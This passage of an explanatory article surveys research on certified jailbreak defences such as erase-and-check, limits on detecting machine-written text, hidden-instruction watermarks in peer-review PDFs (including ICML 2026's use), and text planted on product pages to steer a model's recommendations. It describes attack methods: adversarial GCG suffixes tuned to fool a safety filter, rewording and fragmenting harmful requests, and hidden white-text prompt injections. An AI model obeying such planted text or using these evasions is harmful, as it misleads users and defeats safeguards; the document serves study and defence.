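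The full procedure tries every deletion because any of them might restore the original request. The team also designed three quicker variants that skip most deletions and therefore have no certificate. They tested all three against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, which they generated by adapting GCG to fool the DistilBERT filter. The longest suffixes reduced the detection rate of the filter alone to zero.

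| Variant | How it chooses deletions | Attacks detected | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandEC | Checks a random 30% of the shortened versions | Over 90% | Under 0.03 s |
| GreedyEC | Nine times, deletes the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful | Over 94% | Under 0.06 s |
| GradEC | Gives each token an adjustable weight and uses the filter's gradients to find which to delete | 76% | Under 0.4 s |

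RandEC has only a 30% chance of checking the exact original request, yet it detects more than 90% of the attacks. The filter must therefore often flag a request that still has part of the suffix attached or has lost its last few words. RandEC blocks no more safe prompts than the full procedure. GreedyEC blocks fewer than 4% of them, and it works without specifying where the attacker added tokens.

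The team's own argument is a reason to be cautious about these results. The attack targeted the filter and did not account for the deletions, so an attacker who knew about GreedyEC might find strings that it handles badly. The variants are empirical defences, and the team recommends them only where speed matters more than a guarantee.

### Tests by other researchers

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) included erase-and-check in *JailbreakBench*, a public benchmark of attacks on language models, known as jailbreaks. They allowed 20 deletions and used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, as the filter. Across four attacks on four models, the success rate against erase-and-check ranged from 0 to 25%, and they judged it the most solid of the three defences in their main comparison. The strongest attack succeeded on 78–93% of requests with no defence, 61–88% with a perplexity filter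 and 8–25% with erase-and-check. Against the GCG attack, however, erase-and-check did worse than both other defences on two models. It let through 17% of the attacks on Vicuna, compared with 3–4% for the others, and 3% on GPT-3.5, where the others let through none.

The filter probably explains part of this. If an attack adds at most 20 tokens at the end and still gets through, the filter must also have missed the plain request. Llama Guard was a weak detector by Chao and colleagues' measurements, missing 61% of the harmful cases when they used it to judge pairs of prompts and replies. They also reused attacks made for undefended models, and they warn that attacks designed against a particular defence could succeed more often. The certificate rules this out for short suffixes, but not for other kinds of attack. On 100 harmless requests about the same sensitive topics, the defences did not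 make the models refuse much more often.

The certificate does not protect against rewording. Science News pointed out that an attacker could change words within the request instead of adding to it, and Kumar and colleagues list certificates for such changes as future work. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested 100 attacks in fluent language on six models that anyone can download. On average, the attacks succeeded about 13% of the time with or without erase-and-check, and deleting more text made no difference. Nearly all the successes came from two of the models.

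This finding is consistent with the theorem, because these prompts contain no short block of added text to delete. A reworded request is another harmful prompt P. The certificate still covers tokens added to it, but only at the rate at which the filter detects the new wording. A better filter would therefore raise the guarantee for reworded requests too. The team acknowledges this dependence and notes that with Llama 2 the method is ineffective for the remaining 8% of harmful prompts.

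*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that some language models cannot be made safe by any efficient prompt filter. The proof requires the filter to have less computing power than the model it protects, which is normal in practice because there would be little point in a filter that needed as much. But the proof uses a specially constructed model whose behaviour may be contrived, so it does not establish that filters must fail to protect the chatbots people use.

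### Later certified defences

Several later teams returned to random changes and voting. The influential defence SmoothLLM alters random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the model's replies are harmful. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters in the suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes only that the attack then succeeds with probability at most ε, which a defender can estimate from data. This assumption is more realistic, but an estimate from known attacks may not hold for new ones, the same weakness that led Kumar's team to certificates. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a step that repairs each altered copy before the model reads it, and derives a bound on the probability that the defence succeeds.

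Other work allows the attacker to change the request itself. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes random parts of the user's text and certifies the result against changes to a limited number of tokens. In experiments on Llama 3, the success rate of GCG-style attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, though this figure was measured on actual attacks and is not certified. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues address changes that preserve meaning, such as synonym swaps, and criticise earlier certificates based on deleting words as too loose. A certificate that limits the number of changed words still does not cover a complete rewrite of the request.

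A defender can also check the model's answer, which may be plainly harmful even when the prompt looked innocent. *C-SafeGen* (2026) certifies a limit on the risk of the generated text. It scores that risk with a newer version of Llama Guard, so the guarantee again depends on a classifier.

An attacker may also split a harmful request into fragments across several messages, each harmless by itself. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) proves that a monitor certified to catch the harmful combination may have to flag many harmless ones if it has no examples to show which combination is harmful. Erase-and-check has a milder form of this problem, since its false alarms also increase as it covers more attacks.

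The moderation filters that developers now use with chatbots are empirical defences. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) finds that they can often block most known attacks, although some frustrate users with false alarms and all add cost and delay. Erase-and-check could turn any such prompt filter into a certified defence against short suffixes, but with 20 deletions the filter would run up to 21 times on every prompt.

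## Detecting machine-written text and influencing model recommendations

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested detectors of machine-written text and proved a limit on how well any detector can work. Repeated paraphrasing by a language model weakened every kind of detector they tried, usually with only slight damage to the text. Kumar lists coverage of the paper in The Washington Post, Bloomberg, Wired and New Scientist, among others. The final version appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research in 2025.

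### A limit on every detector

A detector gives each text a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Lowering the threshold correctly flags more machine text but also wrongly flags more human text. The usual summary of performance across all thresholds is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

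The theorem relates this number to the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine writing. Take any set of possible texts, and compare the probability that a machine's text belongs to it with the probability that a human's does. TV is the largest gap that any set can produce. It is 0 if people and machines write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text. For every detector,

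AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

The proof starts with the set of texts that a detector flags at a given threshold. By the definition of TV, the share of machine texts it flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. Plotting the first share against the second as the threshold moves gives a curve that can't rise above a line that starts at height TV and climbs at 45 degrees until it reaches 1. The plot is a square of area 1, and the part above this line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area under the curve is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula.

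If TV is 0.2, the triangle has area 0.32 and the AUROC is at most 0.68. A detector that wrongly flags no more than 1% of human-written texts could then detect at most 21% of machine-written ones. Detecting 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89. The team also constructed cases that attain the bound, so no tighter bound can be derived from TV alone.

How much this matters depends on the size of TV, which nobody can measure directly because there are too many possible texts. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models improve, and they offer two experiments in support. In the first, which used an artificial language with three-token sentences, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. In the second, which used real text, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared only the sequences of groups. Larger versions of GPT-2,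 a 2019 model, came closer to human text on this measure. The second result is weak evidence because merging words into groups can hide differences, so the distance between the original texts may not shrink when the distance between the grouped texts does.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected that TV is close to 1 for any real model. A model chooses its words with a pseudorandom number generator, whose output is determined by a short seed, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of all texts. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector can exploit this without knowing the seed, and proved that the bound still holds for efficient detectors with a negligible correction.

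### More text, more evidence

Another group at Maryland disputed what the bound means in practice. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue that detection is almost always possible with enough text. If one phrase appears in 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts, and nothing else differs, TV is 0.1 and a single text is weak evidence of its source. But among 100 texts from one source, the phrase will appear in about 55 if a machine wrote them and about 45 if a person did. A detector that counts occurrences of the phrase has an AUROC of about 0.92, and with 400 texts it exceeds 0.99.

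In general, Chakraborty and colleagues show that the TV between collections of n independent texts approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. They put the number of texts needed for an AUROC of A at the order of

(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − A)),

so halving TV roughly quadruples the requirement. A longer text helps for the same reason as more texts, and they also derive a version for samples that depend on one another. ICML published the reply in 2024 as *Position: On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*.

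The two theorems are compatible because the bound applies to a collection as well as to a single text, but the collection has a larger TV. The two groups disagree about how much evidence a detector will have. Chakraborty and colleagues consider a social media account with many posts. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that a teacher can't ask a student to write the same assignment many times, and that a person may edit some of a bot's posts. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) leaves open whether detection can improve without extra samples.

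Commercial detectors have since become good at recognising text that a model wrote alone. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested five detectors on reviews of scientific papers. The best, Pangram, caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the human ones, although it may have seen the human reviews during training. Taken at face value, these rates mean that TV was at least 0.98 for those reviews, so the bound did not rule out accurate detection. But when a model had polished a human-written review, Pangram labelled it AI-generated 3.1% of the time, and GPTZero 3.4%. The machine learning conference NeurIPS received more than 75,000 reviews in 2025. If all of them had been polished human reviews, a 3% error rate would have meant about 2,250 false accusations.

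### A planted phrase in peer reviews

*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes how conference organisers can watermark reviews written by a language model, using the PDF they send to reviewers. The organisers hide an instruction in the PDF, for example in white text on the white page, that tells the model to include a particular phrase in its review. A reviewer who reads the paper doesn't see the instruction, but a language model that receives the file does. The organisers later search the reviews for that phrase.

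The most successful watermark was a fake citation at the start of the review. For each paper, the team drew one at random from 109,989 possible citations, made by combining 9,999 common American surnames with the years 2014 to 2024. They also tried a random opening phrase and a rare technical term.

The random draw limits false accusations, because a reviewer who works without a language model and doesn't notice the instruction can't know which phrase the organisers drew. If the review contains v of the 109,989 candidates, the chance that the drawn phrase is among them is v/109,989, whatever the reviewer's style. A test based on style lacks this protection, because someone who naturally writes like a chatbot would trigger it repeatedly. Using a model to polish a draft review doesn't add the watermark either, as long as the reviewer doesn't give the model the paper, which contains the hidden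 instruction.

A conference tests thousands of reviews at once, so even small risks add up. The team therefore limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false accusation among all the reviews. The standard approach, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error equally among the reviews. With 10,000 reviews and a family-wise error rate of 1%, each review may have a false-alarm probability of only one in a million. The test may then flag a review only if the number of candidate phrases in it is at most

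0.01 × 109,989 / 10,000 ≈ 0.11.

Every review that contains its planted phrase has at least one candidate, so the test flags nothing at all. Rao and colleagues instead set one limit for the whole collection:

1. Before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper, count the candidate phrases in each review and add up the counts.
2. If the total is at most 1% of 109,989, which allows 1,099 chance occurrences, keep everything. Otherwise, discard some reviews or candidate phrases until the total is low enough.
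3. Flag every remaining review that contains the phrase planted in its own paper, unless step 2 discarded that phrase.

If people wrote all the reviews, each occurrence of a candidate phrase would have a 1 in 109,989 chance of matching the phrase drawn for its paper. The probability of any match is at most the sum of these chances, 1,099/109,989, which is just under 1%. The new test improves on the Bonferroni correction because many reviews contain no candidate phrase. Those reviews can't cause a false alarm, so the test doesn't correct for them.

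The team tried this on 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, a machine learning conference, after adding 100 generated reviews with planted phrases. The original reviews contained about 320 of the candidate citations by coincidence, well within the limit. The table gives results for each watermark. Its embedding rates are for white text and vary with the model that wrote the review.

| Watermark | Candidate phrases | Generated reviews that contain it | Still present after paraphrasing | Planted reviews caught at 1% family-wise error |
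|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 94–100% | 100% |
| Opening phrase | 1,200 | 80–96% | 0% | 6% |
| Technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 81–95% | 0% |

On average, the fake citation appeared in 98.6% of generated reviews. The test flagged no human reviews in this set, nor any of the 28,028 from 2024. With the fake citation, the expected number of false alarms in the 2021 set was only about 0.003, so the proof is much stronger evidence that false alarms are rare than the fact that none occurred. The other two watermarks show why the number of candidates matters. With only about 1,000 phrases, the limit is so low that the test has to discard most of its chances to detect a generated review.

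The team also used GCG, the attack that prompted the work on erase-and-check, to disguise instructions as gibberish. After the full optimisation, these instructions succeeded in 85–100% of reviews by two models whose internals the team could inspect. The team left open whether they would work on commercial models.

The guarantee covers only false accusations. By contrast, erase-and-check certifies how many harmful prompts it catches, but not how many harmless ones it blocks. Rao and colleagues acknowledge in the PLOS ONE version that a reviewer can escape the watermark by deleting the fake citation. Cropping the last page also removes an instruction placed there. When the team moved the instruction to an earlier page, the instruction worked only 46% of the time in one test and 21% in another. Asking a model to look for hidden text was less effective, as GPT-4o found the fake-citation instruction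 19% of the time.

### Use at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning used a method based on this work in 2026. Its organisers had set up two policies after surveying researchers, according to ICML's *LLM Policy*. One banned the use of language models in reviewing, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Reviewers stated a preference, and the organisers did not assign the ban to anyone who strongly preferred the other policy.

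*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports the outcome. The organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. They flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban. Of these reviewers, 398 were the designated reviewers for 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, and the organisers rejected those papers. The other 108 were not designated reviewers for any active submission. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged. On 26 March they corrected the original post, which had linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers.

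Nihar Shah, one of Kumar's co-authors on the method, was the conference's scientific integrity chair. Kumar is not among the seven organisers who signed the report.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate a family-wise error rate of 0.0001. A person also inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and was only mentioning it. This was necessary because the proof assumes that the reviewer's own words are independent of the draw. The organisers conclude only that each flagged reviewer used a language model at some point, and they do not judge the quality of the reviews.

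The 1% figure is best read as a minimum. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, and the method became public knowledge early in the review period. The organisers accept that the method may catch only careless users who copy a model's output directly.

NeurIPS 2026 also hid instructions in its papers, and some reviewers objected, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover wrote that a trap which presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". He had seen the instruction after converting a PDF into a Word document, and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had planted it. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers said they were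 telling reviewers who noticed the text not to penalise the papers. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved.

Shah told The Transmitter that the method is "viable and feasible" and that researchers had given it "overwhelming support" at ICML. He led that effort, so his account of its reception isn't neutral, but the method flagged enough reviews to show that it can work at scale. Auer's experience is the more serious practical objection because it involves harm to authors, which the limit on false accusations against reviewers does not cover.

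Rao and colleagues' proof may not apply to the NeurIPS version, because it requires the organisers to draw phrases at random for each paper. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and The Transmitter's examples of the requested phrases include "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details.

### Steering a model's recommendations

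Authors can also use hidden text to obtain favourable reviews from a model, and Rao and colleagues warn of this risk. Kumar and Lakkaraju had already studied a commercial version of the problem, which arises because shopping assistants and search engines now give a language model information from product pages and ask it for recommendations. *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024) examined whether a seller could win the top recommendation by adding specially designed text to a product's page.

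Kumar and Lakkaraju made up ten coffee machines and had a language model recommend affordable ones. The model almost never recommended a $199 machine, but with the added text, it became the top recommendation in most runs. This result alone might not worry competitors, since a customer who wants a cheap machine is unlikely to buy an expensive one. They therefore also tested an $89 machine that usually came second. The text often moved it to first place, which it never reached otherwise.

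The effect depended on the order in which the model received the products. When the order varied, a text designed for a fixed order hurt the $89 machine about as often as it helped. A text designed for varying orders gave a clearer advantage.

Kumar and Lakkaraju worry that a seller could gain an unfair edge over rivals without improving the product or lowering its price, and that customers would receive advice that doesn't match what they asked for. They compare the practice to search engine optimisation, in which companies design web pages to rank higher, and call for safeguards. The New York Times covered the study. The experiments used a small fictitious catalogue and an openly available model, and the researchers assumed that the system had already retrieved the seller's page, so the results do not measure how often the manipulation would succeed in a real shop.

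Erase-and-check would not solve this problem with its existing safety filters, which detect harmful requests. A request for an affordable coffee machine is harmless with or without the seller's text.
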